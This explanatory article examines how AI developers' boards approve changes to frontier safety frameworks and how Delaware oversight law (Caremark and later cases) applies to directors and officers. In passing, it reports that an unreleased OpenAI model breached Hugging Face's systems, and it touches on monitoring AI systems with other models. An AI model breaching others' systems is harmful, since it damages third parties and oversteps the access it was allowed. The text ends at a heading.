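# Board adoption of AI safety frameworks and directors' oversight duties

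## What does it mean for a board to adopt an AI safety framework?

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both began as voluntary commitments. OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice.

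A board adopts an AI safety framework when its directors approve it by formal vote and must also approve any later changes the same way. A framework that executives can adopt and change without a board vote is a management policy, even if they tell the board about it. The choice between the two determines whose agreement the company needs before it weakens a safety commitment.

### What a framework contains

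In most AI safety frameworks, the developer names the catastrophes it is worried about and sets a capability threshold for each, the level of ability at which a model could make that catastrophe appreciably more likely. It then describes how it will test for that ability and which safeguards it will have in place once a model crosses the threshold.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model has "High" biological capability if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Before OpenAI releases such a model, it must have robust safeguards against misuse, which might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what users ask of it. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also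 have safeguards during development. The framework addresses severe harms, which OpenAI defines as those that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Stockholders, directors and officers

Stockholders own a company's shares and elect its directors. The directors, acting together as the board, hold the legal power to run the company. Officers, such as the chief executive, manage most of its daily business.

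The main statute is the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. Under Section 141, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter (its founding document, or certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. Stockholders have no general right to make business decisions themselves, but they can change the board. By default, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause, although a board with staggered terms has more protection. A charter can also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. Anthropic did this so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, could elect some of the company's directors.

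A board resolution is a formal decision of the directors. By default, more than half of the directors make a quorum and a majority of those present can pass a resolution, so on a board of nine, three directors can pass one if only five attend. The directors can also act without meeting, but only if all of them consent in writing or electronically. A board can therefore approve a framework after a long debate or just by signing electronically.

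A board can delegate some of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. Under Delaware law, a committee can exercise nearly all the powers of the full board, but it cannot, for example, amend the bylaws (the company's internal rules). A committee could therefore adopt a safety framework if the board had authorized it to.

When a board delegates to management, it leaves a class of decisions to the officers, whose duties come from the bylaws or from board resolutions. Every large company delegates most of its decisions, so it is not unusual for a board to leave its safety framework to the chief executive. Even when directors keep a decision for themselves, they seldom do the underlying work. Delaware Code Section 141(e) allows them to rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. A director who votes on a biological threshold, for example, does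 not need to be a biologist, but will depend heavily on the people who ran the tests.

### Four levels of board involvement

A framework can give the directors no role in changing it, or it can give them a veto. It helps to separate four levels.

| Level | The directors' part in a change | If the directors do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The framework does not mention the board | The change takes effect |
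| Informed | Executives tell the board about the change | The change takes effect |
| Reversible | Directors oversee the decision and may reverse it | The change takes effect |
| Approval | Directors must vote for the change | The old text stays in force |

The biggest difference is in the last column. At the first three levels, a busy or deferential board lets the change through by default, and a director who objects has to organize colleagues to stop it. When the change needs the board's approval, executives have to organize support for it.

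OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at the reversible level because the chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions, including on changes to the framework, and the board may reverse them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at the approval level because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated safety official, propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some rules fall between levels. Under its newer governance framework, OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The section on updates does not specify whether the committee could block one.

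The first three levels differ less in law than the table suggests. A Delaware board can ordinarily overrule its chief executive whether or not a safety framework mentions the board, because the directors hold the power to manage the company. Giving the board a written role mostly helps keep directors informed. They cannot reverse a change they don't know about, and an executive who has promised to report changes will find it harder to let one go unreported.

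If the requirement for a board vote appears only in the framework, the directors can vote to delete it like any other provision. A requirement in the charter would be harder to remove, because most charter amendments also need a stockholder vote.

### Approving the text and approving a release

Directors can have a say over the framework's text, over the release of particular models, or over both. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows the difference. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), reported that it had delayed parts of the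 model's development and release, and judged its strengthened safeguards good enough for release. These decisions applied an existing framework to one model. Between the two announcements, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework itself, and such a revision sets the terms for every later release.

A board can have a lot of power over one kind of decision and little over the other. Anthropic's directors vote on the text, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months, and use them to decide what to develop and deploy. The board is informed afterwards. However, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, both the board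 and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. OpenAI gives its directors more power over releases. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the Safety and Security Committee as overseeing major model releases, with authority to delay one until safety concerns are resolved.

Neither kind of control is a good substitute for the other. Directors who approve only the text leave its interpretation to executives, which matters a great deal when a threshold depends on phrases like "meaningful" assistance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is explicitly responsible for these judgment calls. If directors approve only releases, executives may already have changed the threshold the directors are measuring the model against. A board could insist on approving both, but that would take more time. Most boards meet only a few times a year, while OpenAI was already reporting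 in 2025 that it could release better models more often than ever before.

### The duties behind the vote

Directors are fiduciaries, which means they must use the power the law gives them for someone else's benefit. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware corporate law, sets out their two basic duties.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to critically review what management gives them. Courts typically step in only for gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do.

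The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders rather than themselves. They also may not have the company break the law to make money. Delaware courts treat oversight as part of the duty of loyalty, so directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and respond to warnings.

The business judgment rule is the presumption that protects most board decisions. If a majority of the directors have no conflict of interest and they act with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess the decision, even if it turns out badly. A stockholder who sues only because they think the board set a safety threshold in the wrong place will therefore lose.

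An exculpation clause is a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. It cannot protect them from damages for disloyalty or bad faith, so a stockholder seeking damages from directors covered by such a clause has to prove one of those.

A derivative suit is a lawsuit that a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. The claim and any money recovered belong to the company. Outsiders harmed by an AI model cannot bring one unless they own stock.

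Directors of Anthropic and of OpenAI's for-profit company must also balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit, because both companies are public benefit corporations.

### Why Delaware law matters

American companies can choose where to incorporate, and the law of the chosen state governs relations among directors, officers and stockholders wherever the company has its offices. Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law* cites a study by Robert Daines showing that private companies tend to choose either their home state or Delaware. Anthropic and OpenAI, both headquartered in San Francisco, chose Delaware, as did Alphabet, Google's parent.

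There are exceptions. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023. Mistral AI operates under French company law, and DeepSeek under Chinese company law. OpenAI also has a second board involved, because the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes.

The choice of state makes little difference to who may adopt a framework. Every US state has an equivalent of Section 141, and the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states follow, also puts corporate power under the board's authority, as the textbook publisher Lumen Learning explains. The states differ more over when stockholders can sue and what they have to prove.

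### What a vote can do to a commitment

The obvious argument for board adoption is that it constrains executives. A chief executive under pressure to ship a model can quickly rewrite a management policy. If the board has adopted the policy, the chief executive must persuade the directors to change it, including some who do not work at the company, and the vote is recorded. Until the board changes the policy, an executive who ignores it is defying the board.

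But a board can also approve a weaker framework. The new text then has the directors' authority, along with the presumption that courts give to informed decisions made in good faith, and nobody can complain that executives acted alone. Anthropic has required board approval for changes to its framework since 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 version replaced that commitment with plans that the company expects to achieve on its own and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may well be correct, but one would expect the same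 argument from a company that had found its old promise too burdensome. An outsider who knows only that the directors approved the change cannot tell how hard they tested the argument.

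## Which AI developers' boards approve changes to their frameworks?

Anthropic requires its directors to vote before its safety framework can change. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision afterwards. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published frameworks, and their rules for approving changes may differ from these two.

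Anthropic and OpenAI do differ, but less than their amendment rules suggest. Anthropic keeps many of its specific plans in documents that its directors do not vote on. OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks, with different rules for changing each.

### Anthropic's amendment rule

Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. These rules are in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and which Anthropic still listed as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

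The rule has no exception for minor edits, so executives cannot avoid a vote by calling a change immaterial. This means the board has to vote often. Anthropic published five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and described the changes in one of them as mostly clarifications. Directors who approve a new text every month or so may learn it very well, or they may get used to approving changes without much scrutiny. The public can't tell which from the changelog, because it lists the changes but not the directors' votes or questions.

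The Trust has a weaker role than the board. The directors must consult the trustees about an amendment but don't need their agreement. Elsewhere in the same policy, the Trust must approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, a power Anthropic added in April 2026. The company therefore probably chose the weaker wording for amendments deliberately.

Still, the trustees are in a good position to object. They elect some of the directors, and the Trust appoints its own members. When the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of the company's management and investors. A trustee can therefore oppose an amendment without risking a job that the chief executive controls. But the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the trustees' advice, so outsiders might never learn that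 the board had approved a change over the trustees' objections.

For a Risk Report, Anthropic asks its staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and sends their comments to the board and the Trust with the report. Its amendment rule does not require staff to be asked for such comments, or directors to receive them, before the vote. It is hard to see why directors should get less internal criticism when changing a threshold than when reading a report that applies one.

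### What Anthropic's directors do not vote on

Anthropic once expected its board to approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. It dropped that idea in October 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for board approval to be practical. This is reasonable, but it means executives can change how the company measures a threshold without changing the text the board approved.

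Anthropic puts many of its plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy and sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. It shares the roadmap with the board, the Trust and all full-time employees, and publishes a redacted version. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not require a board vote to revise the roadmap. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

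Similarly, when a Risk Report describes an individual safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or track noteworthy changes and report them, usually in the next Risk Report. Executives can therefore replace one safeguard with another and tell the directors months later, though Anthropic should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

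The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Anthropic uses separate compliance documents where laws such as California's frontier AI statute require something more or different. The requirement for a board vote applies only to the policy. The directors may well approve the compliance documents too, but the policy does not require them to. Readers could easily mistake the board's approval of the policy for approval of the framework the law requires.

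Executives ordinarily approve the Risk Reports too, but the board and the Trust must both approve a report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is an argument based on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

The word "major" matters because the policy sets a lower threshold for disclosure than for a board vote. If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead even partly by marginal risk, the report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument's role was major, but it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgment calls about interpretation. So the officer, who is one of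 the two executives with the final say when the board doesn't vote, can probably decide whether a board vote is required.

Anthropic's board has some protection against loose readings of the policy because staff can report suspected violations anonymously. The board gets a quarterly update on those reports, whether or not the company has substantiated them. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director.

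### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

An appendix to OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, sets out who decides on changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews any proposed change and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

The advisory group is not independent of the person it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and decides whom to reappoint. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which under the framework cannot "filibuster." The group therefore has no power to stop an amendment, but it may still have a lot of influence, because a chief executive who overrules the company's safety experts has to worry about what they will tell the board.

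The directors become involved at the end of the process. The Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. Where necessary, the board can reverse a decision or require a different course of action.

The framework does not require executives to tell the committee about an amendment before it takes effect, or by any particular date afterwards. The directors would presumably notice if OpenAI published a new version, but reversing it then would mean publicly contradicting the chief executive. They will be more reluctant to do that than to send a draft back with questions.

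It is also not entirely clear which directors have this power. The 2025 text refers simply to OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The newer Frontier Governance Framework places the committee under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so the Foundation's board presumably inherited the power of reversal. The for-profit company's directors can ordinarily overrule the chief executive as well.

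OpenAI can lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a capability area, without amending its framework, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. The directors have no special role in the decision.

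This is OpenAI's closest equivalent to Anthropic's marginal risk rule. Anthropic's protection is that its board and the Trust must agree, while OpenAI's is that its safeguards must stay above the other developer's level, however persuasive the argument for lowering them. I would not assume that a vote is the better protection, because a board can approve almost anything, whereas outsiders can at least try to check whether OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger than a competitor's.

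### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its second framework on May 28, 2026, and described it as based on the Preparedness Framework. The new framework applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal requirements, so much of their content overlaps, but some definitions differ. For example, the new framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's.

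Many people can propose an update to OpenAI's newer framework, including the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety and preparedness, the general counsel and the company's executives. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the company needs to make. OpenAI then presents material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI must publish the changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of the update.

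The section's heading refers to an "update and approval process," but the text never names anyone who approves an update. It also doesn't specify whether the presentation has to come before the update takes effect, so a committee could receive it two weeks afterward.

In one respect, though, this rule is stronger than the one in the Preparedness Framework, because it requires executives to bring material changes to the directors. Updates that OpenAI considers immaterial need not go to the directors.

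### How the Safety and Security Committee got its powers

OpenAI's safety committee began as an advisory body that could make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) announced on May 28, 2024 that its board had formed the committee, led by directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five of the company's technical and policy leaders also joined. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

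After that review, OpenAI made the committee more independent. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024), OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Altman was no longer listed. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, gained the authority to delay those releases.

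In the same announcement, OpenAI promised an integrated safety and security framework, with clear criteria for launching models, that the Safety and Security Committee would approve. But the new version of the Preparedness Framework, released seven months later, gave the committee visibility and let the board reverse decisions, and the 2026 framework provided for presentations to the committee.

This looks like a retreat, but the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI did not say that the planned framework was the Preparedness Framework, and the committee may have approved the 2025 text even though the document does not mention its approval. Neither of OpenAI's published frameworks requires the committee to approve the next change. The committee may have further powers under the conditions that state attorneys general placed on OpenAI.

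### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August

OpenAI is now replacing the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced the rewrite on August 18, after it had warned about Astra and another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own post that day said the company intended to involve outside organizations as its approach developed, but did not mention the board.

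The new framework had probably not taken effect by mid-November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on November 17, still used the Tracked Categories and the High and Critical levels of the 2025 version. The 2025 rules also apply to replacing that version, so the chief executive or a delegate can adopt the new framework without a board vote. The new framework could give the board more or less power over later changes.

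The rewrite is late by OpenAI's own expectations. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached a Critical level before that update, and OpenAI rated it under the existing framework. A rule requiring board approval would not have prevented this, because it helps directors block bad amendments but does not make executives write good ones.

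OpenAI's actions in August suggest that requiring board approval for framework changes would be only a fairly small obstacle to tightening safeguards quickly. Before revising its framework, the company paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and required monitoring of many more training runs and tests. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Executives can usually do more than a framework requires without changing it, so a vote mainly delays them when they want to do less or when the framework requires something that no longer makes sense.

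### The documents compared

The table places each document on the four levels of board involvement. Neither company fits neatly on one level.

| Developer and document | Who decides on a change | The directors' part | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | The board | Vote, in consultation with the Trust | Approval |
| Anthropic: Frontier Safety Roadmap | Not specified | Receive the roadmap | Informed |
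| Anthropic: safeguards described in Risk Reports | Executives | Usually learn of changes from a later report | Informed |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or delegate | Can review and reverse the decision | Reversible |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework, material updates | Not specified | Receive a presentation "for oversight" | At least informed |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework, other updates | Not specified | None specified | Silent |

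### A raised threshold, step by step

Suppose that executives at both companies want to raise the threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic's current threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's High threshold is similar. Under the amendment, a model would meet the threshold only if it enabled such a person to complete the whole project without help from a human expert. A model that could help that person with only nine out of ten stages would fall below it.

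At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would both have to endorse the proposal and take it to the board, which would consult the Trust. The trustees might ask why nine stages out of ten is safe enough, and the directors could send the proposal back, but the policy sets no minimum time for this process. If the directors approved the proposal, Anthropic would publish the new text by the day it took effect, so the public might get no advance notice. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm whether the board had voted, but would not assess whether the new threshold was sensible.

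At OpenAI, a proposal for a new threshold would go to the Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive could adopt the threshold even if the group recommended against it, and it would apply unless the board intervened.

OpenAI would then have to decide what to do about its governance framework, because the second of that framework's three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons uses almost the same words as the High threshold. The company could leave that tier alone and measure the same model against two different standards, or it could raise the tier as well. Raising the tier would be hard to call immaterial, so OpenAI would have to present the change to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and publish its reasons within 30 days. The governance framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators, is therefore the directors' best guarantee of hearing about the amendment.

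If each board had seven directors, one was absent and the other six split evenly, a motion would fail under Delaware's default rule. The old threshold would therefore remain in place at Anthropic, where the motion would be to approve the amendment, but the new one would remain in place at OpenAI, where the motion would be to reverse the chief executive's decision.

If Anthropic's executives expected the board to reject a change to the threshold, they could leave it as it is and conclude that a model which coaches a beginner through nine stages does not "significantly help," because the tenth stage is the hard one. The Responsible Scaling Officer has the authority to interpret the policy, and the two executives could approve a Risk Report on that basis. The directors would receive the report and the staff's criticisms of it, and they could still intervene. But much like OpenAI's board, they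 would be trying to undo a decision that executives had already made.

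## What does Delaware law require directors to oversee?

Under Delaware law's oversight duty, directors must set up a reporting system and respond to warnings, above all about the company's most serious legal and safety risks. Directors can breach this duty without voting on anything. For example, if executives misapplied a safety framework and the board never discussed it, a stockholder would have no board decision to challenge and would have to argue that the directors failed to oversee the company.

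That argument is hard to win. Judges dismiss most oversight claims before trial, and the parties usually settle those that survive. No Delaware court had decided a claim about the oversight of AI risk by May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). The best guide to an AI developer's legal position is therefore how courts have treated the boards of companies that made ice cream, aircraft and cancer drugs.

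### Where the duty came from

For decades, Delaware directors mostly did not have to look for wrongdoing until they saw signs of it. In 1963, the state's Supreme Court held in Graham v. Allis-Chalmers that directors with no grounds for suspicion did not have to set up a system to uncover wrongdoing by employees.

The Caremark case of 1996 changed this. Federal investigators accused Caremark International, a health care company, of paying doctors to refer patients to it. The company pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and its stockholders sued the directors to recover the money. According to Quimbee's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, the directors paid nothing in the settlement, and the board agreed to more cautious policies, such as creating a compliance and ethics committee.

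Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, had to decide whether the settlement was a fair exchange for the claims the stockholders were giving up. He approved it because he thought the claims were weak. He found no evidence that the directors had lacked good faith in their monitoring or had knowingly let the company break the law.

To value the claims, though, Allen had to explain what duties directors owe, and that explanation is the part of the opinion that lasted. Bubb and Cohen (2026), in *Splitting Caremark's Atom*, describe the opinion's main innovation as making oversight an affirmative duty. Directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reasonable information and reporting system, even if nothing has gone wrong. Allen left the system's design to the board's business judgment and accepted that no system would catch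 everything. He also set a very high bar for liability by requiring a sustained or systematic failure of oversight.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the Caremark standard in Stone v. Ritter on November 6, 2006. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The stockholders who sued the directors lost because the bank had a compliance program that reported to the board, and the employees' failures did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith. Law360's *Delaware Supreme Court Adopts "Caremark" Standard In Assessing Director Oversight Liability* (2006) predicted that the decision would give directors additional comfort.

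After Stone, directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- They never make a good-faith attempt to set up a reporting system or controls.
- They have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a red flag, a warning that suggests the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm.

### Boards with no system for the main risk

For more than a decade after Stone, few plaintiffs succeeded with either kind of claim. The turning point was Marchand v. Barnhill, which arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people who had eaten Blue Bell Creameries ice cream.

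Jack Marchand, a stockholder, obtained the company's records and used them to show what the directors had not discussed. According to VanHofwegen's case brief, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the reports do not appear in the minutes of that year's board meetings. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

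The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in June 2019. Delaware Lawyer (2020) notes that the justices acknowledged that courts defer to boards, including when illegal or harmful activity has gone undetected. But they thought Blue Bell's directors might not have tried to monitor food safety at all. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, the court called food safety "mission critical," and the board itself had to monitor it. Managers had followed some food regulations and had told the board about operations in general, but this did not show that the directors had a way to learn about contamination.

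Judges haven't given a precise test for a mission-critical risk. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, infers from the cases that such a risk usually involves legal compliance in the company's core business, where a failure could impair its ability to operate. A company with several businesses can also have a mission-critical risk in one of its key operations. Catastrophic misuse would clearly be a mission-critical risk for Anthropic, which mostly sells access to its models. It would be less clear for Alphabet, which makes a great deal of money from search advertising, but the size of its other businesses would not by itself rule this out.

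In 2021, the Court of Chancery applied Marchand to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. According to a summary by Patrick Meson, an in-house lawyer at a New York investment bank, the stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors received no regular safety reports, and that they failed to act after the first crash, in 2018. The court let both kinds of claim go forward. Boeing's executives had sometimes given the board safety information, but the directors had relied on them to decide when to do so. The law firm MoFo concludes from the case, in *Red Flags Everywhere!*, that general discussions of risk and occasional updates may not be enough when a risk is mission critical.

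The claim against Boeing's directors settled for $237 million, which Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* describes as the largest settlement ever in a Delaware oversight case.

The lack of a responsible board committee can still matter in an oversight claim. In September 2025, the Court of Chancery allowed a claim against former directors of a bankrupt pharmaceutical company to proceed. Morris James (2026), a Delaware law firm, reports that the plaintiff had pointed to the company's heavily regulated industry and its lack of such a committee.

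None of these rulings requires a particular structure. An AI developer's board could monitor catastrophic risk through a committee, or put it on the agenda of every full meeting. The board would have a much weaker legal defense if it relied only on the chief executive's promise to mention anything important.

### Boards that ignore a warning

A board with a good reporting system can still breach the duty if it ignores warnings. Clovis Oncology was developing a lung cancer drug on which the company's future depended. According to the stockholders, its directors received reports suggesting that managers were overstating how well the drug worked by counting patients whose improvement had not been confirmed by later scans, which broke the clinical trial's rules. The directors allegedly did nothing, and the share price collapsed when the true figures came out.

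In October 2019, the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim against the Clovis directors. The Safra Center quotes the court's view that boards must oversee mission-critical operations "more rigorously." The directors had monitored the trial closely enough to receive the warnings, which made it easier to infer that they had chosen to ignore them.

Directors can be liable for ignoring a warning only if it reached them. Blue Bell's board could not have consciously ignored listeria reports it never saw, so the claim against it rested mainly on the lack of a reporting system. The rule gives boards a perverse incentive to hear fewer warnings. Having to set up a reporting system reduces that incentive, but a board can meet the requirement with a system that misses many problems.

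Directors may also receive warnings about the monitoring system itself. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Pierluigi Matera argues that companies increasingly use AI to detect problems and filter what the board hears. Directors are not liable merely because such a tool missed something. But a court may infer that they consciously disregarded the problem if they keep relying on the tool after learning that it is producing false negatives or that whistleblower complaints contradict its results. No court has yet tested Matera's argument, but it seems especially relevant to AI developers, whose directors may depend on models to monitor other models.

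Directors' responses to warnings do not have to succeed. After its record settlement, Boeing faced another oversight suit, which the Court of Chancery dismissed. Cooley attributes the dismissal to the board's good-faith effort to establish, use and monitor an oversight system, and to the documents recording that effort.

### Officers have the duty too

In McDonald's (2023), the Court of Chancery squarely held for the first time that officers have an oversight duty. Stockholders alleged that the company's global head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. In January, the court refused to dismiss the claim against him. In March, it dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings.

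An officer's duty usually covers only the area the officer runs. The head of human resources must make a good-faith effort to gather information about harassment and report serious problems upward, but does not have to monitor food safety. A chief executive's area is the whole company. An official like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would have an obvious area of responsibility and could not excuse inaction by pointing out that the board had a safety committee.

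Officers' oversight duties matter here because executives make most of the decisions under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. Executives also see warnings earlier and in more detail than directors do, so it may be easier to prove what they knew. But stockholders still have to prove that an officer acted in bad faith, just as they do for a director.

### Why carelessness is not enough

To win an oversight case, a stockholder must show that the directors knew they were failing to do their job; showing gross negligence is not enough.

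This was partly because Delaware courts changed how they classify oversight. Allen had treated it as part of the duty of care. In Stone, the Supreme Court moved it to the duty of loyalty, reasoning that a director who consciously neglects a known duty is disloyal to the company. The change made oversight claims harder to prove, but directors facing them cannot rely on exculpation clauses, which do not cover disloyalty.

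Delaware's legislature authorized those clauses in 1986. *Directors Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009) explains that the legislature was reacting to a court decision that had held directors liable for approving a merger too hastily, and that critics thought the decision would discourage people from serving as outside directors. The same concern applies to oversight. Thousands of employees can break rules in ways that a part-time director has little chance of noticing, and the company's losses can be many thousands of times the director's fee. If directors had to pay whenever a judge thought their monitoring was poor, many sensible people would decline the job.

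Directors rarely record an intent to neglect their duties, so courts have to infer bad faith from circumstances. Roy Shapira's *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) identifies the evidence courts look for, including how central the risk was to the business, how closely past warnings matched the later problem, and how clear the legal obligation was. Blue Bell made ice cream, so contamination was an obvious and central risk. If a board ignores the main way its product could kill people, a judge may reasonably doubt that the failure was innocent.

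Anyone suing over AI safety is likely to have trouble providing the third kind of evidence, because courts usually require a sign that the company was breaking the law, and a voluntary commitment is not a law.

### How a judge dismisses a claim

Most oversight claims fail because of a rule about who may bring them. A derivative claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. A stockholder must either ask the board to sue or convince a judge that asking would be futile.

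Asking the board to sue is futile if at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially. A director might not be impartial because they gained personally from the misconduct, face a substantial likelihood of being held liable, or are too close to someone in either position. Stockholders who sue over poor oversight usually argue that the directors face liability. If an exculpation clause protects those directors, the stockholders must describe specific facts suggesting bad faith before they can question witnesses or demand internal emails. Their main source of evidence at this stage is a books-and-records demand, a request to inspect company documents under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law.

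A case about B. Riley Financial, an investment bank, shows how these rules work together. In 2023, B. Riley helped Brian Kahn, a friend of its founder, take Franchise Group private. The board discussed the deal for just over an hour, using outdated projections, and approved it by written consent the next day. Months later, authorities linked Kahn to a fraud at Prophecy, a separate investment firm. Franchise Group went bankrupt, and B. Riley wrote down its investment by about $490 million.

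In *Marchner v. Riley* (2026), three of B. Riley's nine directors did not contest that they lacked independence, so the stockholder needed to disqualify only two more. Vice Chancellor Will held that the stockholder had not done so and dismissed the case on March 30.

The claim that the board had no oversight system failed because the stockholder's own complaint described an audit committee that met regularly, outside auditors, and lawyers who reported to the committee. An auditor had found weaknesses in how the company valued investments and how it identified deals with insiders, but those weaknesses did not mean the board had no system.

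The claim that the directors had ignored warnings failed for several reasons. The stockholder argued that the directors should have known about the problems, but the law required evidence that they actually knew. The falling projections and credit downgrades were signs of a bad investment, not of illegal conduct. The fraud had happened at another company, which B. Riley's directors had no duty to monitor. And when evidence of the fraud emerged, the board had two law firms investigate whether B. Riley was involved.

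I think the decision states current law correctly, but it sets a low standard for the quality of oversight. An AI developer whose safety committee met regularly and hired outside experts would probably defeat a claim that it had no oversight system, even if the committee was not very good at its job. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so the directors of the for-profit company might have to show that the committee's findings reached them, or that they monitored safety in some other way.

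### How often claims survive

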